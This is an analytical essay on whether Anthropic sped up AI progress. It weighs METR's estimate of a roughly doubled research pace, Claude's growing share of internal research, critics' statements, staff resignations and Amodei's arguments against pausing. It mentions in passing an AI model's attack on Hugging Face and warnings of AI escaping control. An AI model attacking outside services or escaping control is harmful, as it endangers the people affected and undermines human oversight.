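But Anthropic held this preference before its quarrel with the Trump administration. In July 2024, writing about a state bill, it wanted early intervention against a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. A month later, Amodei called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". The October draft applied much the same test for intervention, although by then Anthropic considered the dangers far closer.

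## How did the charge change when Anthropic became a leading product company?

In 2024, when Anthropic asked California to soften a safety bill, its critics mostly complained that it had given OpenAI another competitor. By the time its federal bill leaked in October 2026, many of them thought Anthropic was setting the pace of AI development. A company behind the leader can speed up AI only through its effect on others, by alarming the leader or giving it ideas, but a company in the lead can also do so directly, by reaching each level of capability before anyone else.

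### The growth of the business

Anthropic had about 40 employees when Sam Bankman-Fried invested in 2022, and it now has 5,300. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic, which was growing faster, made up more of the total. Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it earned most of the revenue. If it could, the whole industry would have more to spend on chips, and AI might advance faster everywhere. But if Claude had not existed, some of that money would have gone to OpenAI, which would also have spent it on chips.

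In October, Nathan Calvin published a list of grievances, summarised by Mowshowitz, that included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy use of the company's computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his September call for a slower pace. Both points are fair, but critics object to what frontier companies do as ordinary business.

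Anthropic's models had also taken the lead. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as "conquering the frontier" in the winter and spring of 2026, and in July called it the world's most valuable start-up. Calvin's list also included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is very different from the plan to stay behind that Gwern remembered from 2022.

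Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale and another $26 billion through a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic, which Wei Dai declined to back at a valuation of $1 billion, was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the share price would fall if the company made safety decisions that hurt its profits, and that investors would then have reason to pressure the company. Investors can't abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust unless all seven co-founders agree.

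On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and not to bend to business pressure. The company paused new releases later that month, which fits his promise about releases but doesn't show whether the company kept his promise about training.

Success has led some safety researchers to fear Anthropic more than its rivals. Few would have done so when its best model trailed GPT-4. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

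### How AI speeds up AI research

Critics originally argued that Anthropic sped up AI by prompting OpenAI to react. Their newer argument is that Anthropic speeds up its own research by using Claude. When a researcher has an idea for getting more capability out of the same computing power, someone has to write the code, train a small model to test the idea, read the results and decide what to try next. Claude writes nearly all the code at Anthropic and does a growing share of the other steps, so the company can test more ideas. Anthropic uses the ideas that work to train a better Claude, which then does more of the next round.

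Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR, the group that assessed Anthropic's speed, but took no part in that study. Better models come from more computing power for training and better methods of using it. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. If methods used to account for half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they accounted for two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

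Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, as if each of them had ten days for every actual day. Hiring ten times as many people would probably not achieve this, since people on large teams get in each other's way.

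Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, but this may be weak confirmation. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people are bad at making such judgements. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour matters more, researchers need less help from AI to produce the same result.

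Faster research could produce models that speed up research further. On what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation, this would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. The extrapolation fails if research becomes limited by something AI cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

### What METR measured

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best evidence that this process is under way. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models.

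The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
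| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That explanation no longer works when the recent internal models are included, and an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rises to 1.9.

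METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

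The size of the speed-up surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thought they should have anticipated it, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

One reason for caution is that the tests mostly set tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to work where success is harder to define, such as deciding which research is worth doing. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. It suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic's redactions extend to the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR wrote that much of the redacted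 material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides had significant uncertainty about it.

None of these numbers measures Anthropic's effect on the industry. Even the calculation that includes other developers cannot separate what they did because of Anthropic from what they would have done anyway.

### The company's own figures

Anthropic's figures for code are more striking but harder to interpret. It reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but research output does not necessarily rise in proportion to code. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher gets done if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

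The replies to Kwa on LessWrong show how much the gain from faster coding depends on the rest of the job. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, the freed time would only let them do twice as much of the other work, so they would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limits output less strictly than this or that much of the new code isn't necessary. One commenter described the second possibility from experience of product work, where their team could test more ideas more easily but found good ones about as often as before.

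In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The ratings may be rough, but the increase is large enough to matter even so. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

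But the share of work that Claude leads does not measure the rate of progress. A reader of the Redwood Research blog pointed out that such percentages ignore how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. If Claude makes a certain kind of minor experiment almost effortless, Anthropic may run thousands more, and Claude's share of the work will rise much faster than the value of the results. The share can also understate Claude's contribution if Claude leads only a few projects but they are the ones that matter.

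Better surveys could settle part of this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed surveying employees who understand the different meanings of productivity and care about forecasting, rather than a representative sample. The post's author expected to shorten their timelines substantially if the gain proved much larger than they thought.

The last of the company's measures is its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the company had already exceeded two. In early November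 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it said that it had.

The announcement is less of a measurement than it sounds because, as Cotra explains, progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made counts towards the threshold, provided that AI is a plausible cause. It is still some evidence, as an admission from a company about to sell shares, but only about Anthropic's own research.

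### The MisAnthropic Statement

The new form of the charge reached its widest audience on 18 November, the day before the share sale, in the three sentences of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It ends by calling on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

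The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), where it described itself as joining a coalition, but it later said in its newsletter that it had led the statement. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good.

The list supports the first part. The signatories include the alignment researchers Nate Soares, Geoffrey Irving and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as well as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and the leaders of PauseAI. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that the industry oversells its models, also signed. So did the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Signatories from the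 industry include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI. Some signatories therefore have a commercial interest in the matter, and many of the most eminent have no special knowledge of AI timelines.

Some of the charges are stronger than others. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety supported the first by pointing out that Anthropic pitched self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, which is hard to reconcile with its warnings. "Quietly" fairly describes how Anthropic dropped its promise in 2024 to prepare financially for a pause, but not the much larger change of February 2026, which the company announced and explained at length. The charge of self-serving lobbying fits the leaked federal bill better than it fits Anthropic's opposition to a freeze on state laws.

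The statement does not claim that Anthropic has made AI arrive sooner, so someone who believes the company has had no effect on the timing could still sign it. The preface says that "Anthropic and its rivals" are racing towards superintelligence through self-improvement, and singles out Anthropic only for presenting itself as a safety company.

Ten days later, in Nolan's article on the split with the safety movement, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company has tried to create a race to the top and remains true to its vision. This general defence does not explain why a company that considers self-improvement so dangerous should try to reach it early.

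### Would rivals have automated research anyway?

The preface to the statement contains the best argument for Anthropic on timelines, which is that removing one leading company might make little difference if all of them are automating their research. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 expert workshop, described AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. Some observers thought full automation and rapid acceleration might follow, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI says about its own work, as well as with what Anthropic says.

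The strength of the argument depends on how fast Anthropic's rivals are moving. Suppose Anthropic leads the next company by what used to be six months of progress. If both have doubled their speed, the rival is now only three months behind, and Anthropic's direct effect on the date of any new capability is at most three months. If only Anthropic has doubled its speed, its lead grows each year by what used to be a year of progress, and its effect on the date keeps growing. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to measure OpenAI and Google as METR measured Anthropic.

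Anthropic could also speed up its rivals if its methods leaked through publications, departing staff or the behaviour of its products. One LessWrong contributor thought that Anthropic's work on automated research shortened timelines "at least a little", though not by much, and that leaks were probably a small part of that effect. As far as this contributor knew, Anthropic had revealed little about reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, until OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had largely shown how to build them.

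The redactions in METR's report fit that view, as does Anthropic's 2023 policy on publishing. But the redactions also slightly weaken the company's defence. If Anthropic knows things that would speed up its rivals, they have not yet discovered everything it has, and would presumably be slower without Anthropic. Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, so the redactions don't show how far behind the rivals are.

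The contributor worried more about pressure on OpenAI. A company has ordinary reasons to delay a product, such as bugs and security holes, even if its leaders care nothing about catastrophe. With only two or three real competitors at the frontier, each gives the others a reason to stop checking and ship. In late 2026 Altman called the rivalry among all the main developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad. Rivals who cannot see each other's unreleased models have to guess how capable those models are, and may overestimate them. METR's report contained no technique they could copy, but learning from it that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed could spur them on. The public needs the same figures to judge the danger, though, so keeping them secret would be a poor remedy.

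Anthropic might also make the race worse without shortening it, which the same contributor thought was the more likely harm. When a company known for its caution sets out to automate AI research and talks of gaining a lasting advantage, other companies and governments may decide they must do the same, and become more hostile to one another when they most need to cooperate. The contributor expected that a credible public move away from racing would help, depending on how Anthropic went about it.

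The contributor could not see how automating research quickly made sense for Anthropic unless it expected to gain a lead, and doubted that the lead would be large. Either a small or a large lead is awkward for the company's defenders. If rivals are close behind, Anthropic has done little to speed up AI, but it also has little time to spend on safety before they catch up. If it has a long lead, it has room to slow down, but it is also the company speeding up AI.

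## What have former and serving staff said?

Anthropic's staff are among the few people who can compare what the company publishes with what happens inside it, because Anthropic has redacted much of what METR learned about the company's pace. They know how fast the work goes, what reasons managers give for the speed, and how worried their colleagues are. But they have no special knowledge of what OpenAI or Google would have done without Anthropic.

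Former employees have made quite different complaints. Shaya Zarkesh says outright that Anthropic has accelerated AI, and Neel Nanda worries that it has. Jacob Coxon accuses both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing. Ivan Vendrov's and Mrinank Sharma's criticisms hardly concern speed.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote in seven posts on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

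He complained that the safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, and that a private company should not be making such a decision for everyone. He did not call the work fake, a point Stanciuc stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In an interview the next day, which Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

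Fortune's headline referred to what Coxon saw in three years at "the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He could describe the mood there in the summer of 2026 and compare it from experience with OpenAI's, as few people can. He had no first-hand knowledge of Anthropic's founding, its alleged promise about the frontier, or the early versions of its scaling policy. His posts help to explain why Anthropic hurries, but he doesn't claim in them that Anthropic made OpenAI go faster.

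His motives look better than most. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any shares, and he left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's.

Coxon was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought an AI model's attack on Hugging Face that summer had made such agreements more feasible. He considered a worldwide race a harder problem, and thought preventing it might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He left the industry himself, and urged researchers at frontier companies to call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

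### Colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon the next day and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Coxon was right that people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. Amodei said on television that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

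Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and about what staff believe, but he did not endorse the whole thread. He did not say that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly or that it had brought the danger closer. He is about as well placed as anyone to judge the state of alignment research, since he leads that work. His concern also predated the thread, as he had written something similar for his colleagues a year earlier. In the public version, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones.

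Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also recommended Coxon's thread, speaking in a personal capacity. He said that people at AI companies generally worry more the more senior they are. According to Marks, the companies can nudge models towards better behaviour but have no method that makes them reliably safe. To the extent that the companies have a plan, he said, it is to make models good enough at alignment research that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks said companies carry on because they believe less responsible developers would otherwise win, and because of commercial incentives, which Coxon had not mentioned.

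This account makes the dispute over acceleration harder to settle, because if the plan for safety depends on models that can do research, Anthropic's safety work needs much the same abilities that its critics blame for speeding up AI. Marks said that many employees desperately want to slow down. Marks had signed an open letter asking for that and was staying at Anthropic in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely.

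### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on training models to operate computers before leading its research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He then talked to hundreds of people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. He explained what had changed his mind in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

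In the letter, Zarkesh says he believes that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He credits the company with valuable safety research and with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run. But he worries that good intentions make it too easy to justify staying ahead. If you think your company will do more good than its rivals, you have an altruistic reason to keep it in the lead, and then to give up safety principles that might make it fall behind. He came to find the bar for any decision that risked falling behind disturbingly high.

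His examples include the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. He also mentions zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no record of what a business customer does with its models. Anthropic had decided to stop offering this, then changed its mind. Zarkesh treats this as Anthropic abandoning a safety policy because of competition, presumably because records of use help a company spot misuse.

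Zarkesh also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. This fits what Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern thought they had heard from Amodei in 2022. But Zarkesh arrived seven months after Claude 3 was released, so he must have learned about the earlier stages from other people. He also calls the middle stage a strategy, not a promise.

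Zarkesh says in a single sentence that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and helping China through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. In that sentence he gives no figures and names no decision that either rival took because of Anthropic. In his old job he would have seen how quickly Anthropic's research was moving. He may have learned how rivals reacted from conversations since then, but evidence of that would need to include a particular decision, a date and a reason, like the evidence that people gave Reuters about ChatGPT.

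In distillation, the least familiar of the three, outsiders train a model on another model's answers. They can do this only once they can use that model, so the harm comes from the models Anthropic releases, not those it keeps to itself. Without Claude, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic speeds them up only to the extent that Claude's answers are better or easier to get.

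Zarkesh is more concerned about Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and China, which he thinks have hampered cooperation. Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier weakens if it thinks better of its rivals, so it has a motive to keep thinking badly of them. Employees have the same motive, because someone who has built a life around doing good will find it painful to suspect that the work did harm. Zarkesh says he did not recognise how much this had affected his own reasoning until he left. He had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site relaying Business Insider's account of the letter.

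Coxon, who had worked in a different part of the company, had complained of paranoia about OpenAI and China two and a half months earlier, so it is less likely that Zarkesh was describing only his own team. Anthropic may still be right to distrust its rivals, even though it has a motive for doing so, since the Amodeis and their colleagues had worked under Sam Altman at OpenAI.

Zarkesh cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses as evidence that the company has changed. These losses measure how badly a model predicts text, which gives a rough idea of how pretraining is going, and frontier companies guard them closely. He calls their publication "a true olive branch", made with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and he thought it insulting that Amodei gave it one sentence in an essay. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would do well under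 a limit based on it, and that the losses are a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. Fortune (2026) had also reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist, called racing towards self-improving models risky and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Statements like Pachocki's are easy to make, but the disclosure gave competitors something useful. Neither proves that OpenAI would keep to an agreement, though both suggest that asking for one would not have been absurd.

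### Departures that were about something else

Vendrov worked at Anthropic around 2023. His October essay *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) attacks the company, despite its title. He thinks Anthropic is built to accumulate power as long as it never looks like the villain, "or at any rate, not worse than Sam Altman". He says its people want to see themselves as good and make real sacrifices to do so, but that a large organisation can only coordinate around looking good rather than being good.

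The most useful part of the essay is Vendrov's firsthand account of the policy team. He writes that when he was at Anthropic, the team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser, in effect its department for AI, and so to influence even the country's strategy towards China. Other parts are openly imaginary, including a scene in a tent at a desert festival where the founders decide to start the company.

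Vendrov's charge concerns influence in Washington, so someone could accept all of it and still think that Anthropic had no effect on timelines. But it suggests a different reason for the behaviour that troubled Zarkesh. A company that needs only to look better than its main rival can loosen its standards whenever the rival's are looser still. Zarkesh attributes the drift to altruism and Vendrov to an organisation's desire for power, though people inside the company would probably find the two hard to tell apart.

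Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing misuse. His own projects included defences against people using AI to make biological weapons, and a study of why models flatter their users. His last day was 9 February 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others did not. He mentioned neither that policy nor the pace of development in his resignation letter, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic* (mrinank, 2026). He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", and that he hoped to study poetry.

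Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma came closest to an accusation in writing that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma had written more about this in two internal documents, on planning for high-risk worlds and on holding the company to its safety mission, but confidentiality agreements prevented their release. The letter itself is not evidence that Anthropic sped up AI, and the documents might support the critics or might describe the ordinary frustrations of a growing company.

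### The staff who reject the charge

The employee who joined in 2021 and dismissed much of Remmelt Ellen's essay also had conditions for resigning, some fixed and others dependent on judgement. The published examples included a severe or wilful breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee had resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet, and said that private information supported the decision to remain.

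Outsiders could learn something from the employee's decision to stay if they could tell when Anthropic had met these conditions. One reader replied that the company's leaders had already let a convenient misconception about the policy stand, misleading the public and even staff to some extent. Another doubted that the trust exercised any real oversight, in which case abolishing it might change little. After version 3 of the policy came out, someone asked what would count as a breach if that version did not. If Anthropic can avoid a breach by changing the rule first, a promise to resign over breaches constrains it very little.

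None of those published conditions is about speed. Someone could stay at Anthropic under all of them even if it doubled the pace of AI development, as long as it followed its current policy and kept the trust. The employee's judgement that the company does good overall may well be honest and well informed. It doesn't contradict Zarkesh on acceleration, because a person can think that Anthropic has made powerful AI arrive sooner and that its safety work makes up for that.

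Hubinger has called Anthropic "very good", adding that readers should bear in mind that he works there. In *evhub's Shortform*, he asked forum members what the company should do differently and explained that part of his team's job was to find its safety mistakes. He said they could answer that it should shut down, but that he had already heard that suggestion.

The replies to Hubinger challenged Anthropic's strategy. One person argued that the company would have to be extremely sure that it must worsen an arms race in order to do alignment research, and thought this less than 50 per cent likely. Another doubted that Hubinger's team would really challenge the beliefs behind the strategy. A third said that a workplace influences people in ways they can hardly notice, even when they are trying to do what matters most. Zarkesh said something similar about himself after leaving. Anthropic pays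 Hubinger's team to look for the company's mistakes, and he has publicly said things that embarrass the company, so he is clearly free to disagree about the danger. It is less clear that anyone in his position could conclude that Anthropic should never have entered the race and still want to work there.

### What the severance agreements kept quiet

Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff became public because of a scandal at OpenAI. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on agreements that barred OpenAI's former staff from disparaging the company or disclosing the agreements. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked everyone who was free of such an agreement to say so publicly, so that readers could draw their own conclusions about those who stayed silent.

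Oliver Habryka soon revealed Anthropic's agreements too. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied for the company that it had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since 1 June 2024. He also said nobody at Anthropic had ever risked losing shares they already owned. That risk had been the worst feature of OpenAI's arrangement. One reader asked why Anthropic had not disclosed this until Habryka forced it to.

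Neel Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after working there for six months. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he published wording from the agreement he had signed. He and the company each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and to keep "the terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. He could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British law. Anthropic gave him cash for signing and paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thought was to its credit. Looking back, he felt that he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

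Nanda, a former employee, was for two years under an agreement that could have stopped him from criticising Anthropic for speeding up AI. When the company released him from it, he said he was broadly a fan and had encouraged friends to take safety jobs there. His biggest criticism was of its willingness to push the frontier and worsen race dynamics. He could imagine good reasons for doing so, but thought the company should state them publicly and explain why its policy had changed since the first Claude. He had left before Claude went on sale, so he was judging that change from outside.

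Nobody has published the number of people who signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, not to everyone who resigns, and at least one person who left in 2023 said he was never asked. Another forum member, who had founded a start-up, found both kinds of clause in the standard letters its advisers supplied. Anthropic may therefore have copied them without much thought, but that doesn't change their effect on what the public heard. The lack of complaints from people who left before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

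A complaint that Anthropic is speeding up AI should fall under McCandlish's exception for safety concerns, but a cautious person might want a full release like Nanda's before relying on that exception. Coxon, Zarkesh and Vendrov spoke openly in 2026, so the silence of people who left recently is rather more informative than it used to be. Outsiders still can't learn anything from it about documents like Sharma's.

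### Shares and pledges

Shares affect more of these current and former staff than the old agreements did. Zarkesh stayed for nearly two years, so unless he gave up or sold his shares, he was criticising a company whose success would make him richer. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for superintelligence while the company was preparing to sell shares. People seldom invent statements that could cost them money, so these criticisms deserve more weight than praise from the same people would.

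Many employees plan to give away much of their money, which reduces the selfish motive but not the conflict of interest. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, an employee said they had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, the most that Anthropic would match. They expected to donate most of the rest too, but had not yet been able to sell any. Anthropic adds three shares for every one donated by employees who joined before about June 2024, and one for every one donated by those who joined later. If an early employee with $10 million in shares pledged half, charities could receive $20 million including the match.

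If the share price halved, those charities would lose $10 million. An employee who doesn't care about money but cares a lot about what the donations could do would therefore have a strong reason to hope that Anthropic is good for the world, and to doubt arguments that it isn't. The employee from 2021 sensibly promised to ignore the money, but people are bad at noticing this sort of influence on themselves.

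## How have Anthropic's leaders answered?

Anthropic's leaders mostly reply that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, and that a careful company among the leading developers makes the others more careful. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, traces both claims to the company's founding and thinks only the first has held up well. Neither claim rules out that Anthropic has brought powerful AI forward a little while also making it safer. Dario Amodei, who speaks for the company most often, has defended both claims for years, but he has changed his position on how close to the front of the field the company should be and on whether anyone can slow the technology down.

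### From keeping up to leading

Anthropic's early argument, set out in its 2023 core views, was that safety researchers needed advanced models to study. A company has to be near the front to build such models, but it does not have to lead, and in 2022 Amodei was still saying that Anthropic should not race ahead.

On 6 October 2023, less than three weeks after Anthropic issued its scaling policy, Amodei explained it on Logan Bartlett's podcast. He rejected building as fast as possible, and said that a pause "doesn't make much sense to me either". His objection covered fixed-length pauses as well as indefinite ones, including the six-month pause that thousands of people had requested in an open letter that March. In the same interview he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. The scaling policy was his middle way. It let Anthropic keep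 building until tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the company's safeguards, and while that rule stood, he could tell critics that the company had a condition for stopping.

In July 2025 Dario Amodei appeared on the Big Technology podcast, partly to answer people who called him a doomer (transcript, The Singju Post). He said that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he understood what the technology could do for people. If AI will cure diseases, more people will die if it is delayed, which is a reason not to slow down even without rivals. He also rejected an accusation by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that he wanted only Anthropic to build AI. Fortune (2025) called the interview candid and emotionally charged.

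In November 2025 Dario Amodei told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that governments should regulate AI more heavily and leave fewer decisions to the heads of technology companies. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amodei included himself among those who should not be in charge.

He was much less willing to discuss stopping. On another podcast that year, *Cheeky Pint*, he said he was "not at all an advocate" of a pause and that "it's just not possible". He said that America's adversaries would carry on, and that when he had proposed even slight restraint, he had found "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

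In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive had said that pausing didn't make sense. Now he was saying that nobody could do it, which is a prediction about other people and harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own plans. The company had said in 2023 that it might one day have to press for a halt to AI progress. If it meant this, it had a reason to keep a halt possible by helping to work out how one could be agreed and enforced, but he was telling large audiences that there was no point in trying.

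### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei made the argument in an essay of about 20,000 words, "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. He warned that AI might escape control, help terrorists or entrench dictators, and that AI better than people at essentially everything was probably only a few years away. He also wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable".

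He argued that the recipe for these systems is so simple that anyone with enough data and computing power can build them, so if one company doesn't, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is worth too much for them to give up voluntarily. He saw no way of enforcing an agreement. The word "nearly" matters for the charge against Anthropic, because in using it he concedes that each company at the frontier brings the date forward a little.

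Amodei did see a way to achieve what he called a "slight moderation" in AI development. The United States and its allies could deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them, which would put it a few years behind. Democracies could then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. But American companies are also racing one another, and each could use the extra time to try to beat the rest. Amodei proposed managing that race through a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation. He admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest proposals Anthropic had made so far.

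A month later Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, used similar reasoning in Time magazine to defend dropping the company's promise to stop.

One reader of the essay noticed that Amodei used two standards of proof. Amodei dismissed predictions that AI will inevitably seize power, saying they rest on a "vague conceptual argument" about incentives. His own prediction that countries will never agree to slow down also rests on an argument about incentives, and he was far more confident in it. He had some experience to support it, having proposed mild restraints and met fierce opposition. But that experience reflects American politics in 2025 and is weak evidence of what China would accept if Washington made a serious offer.

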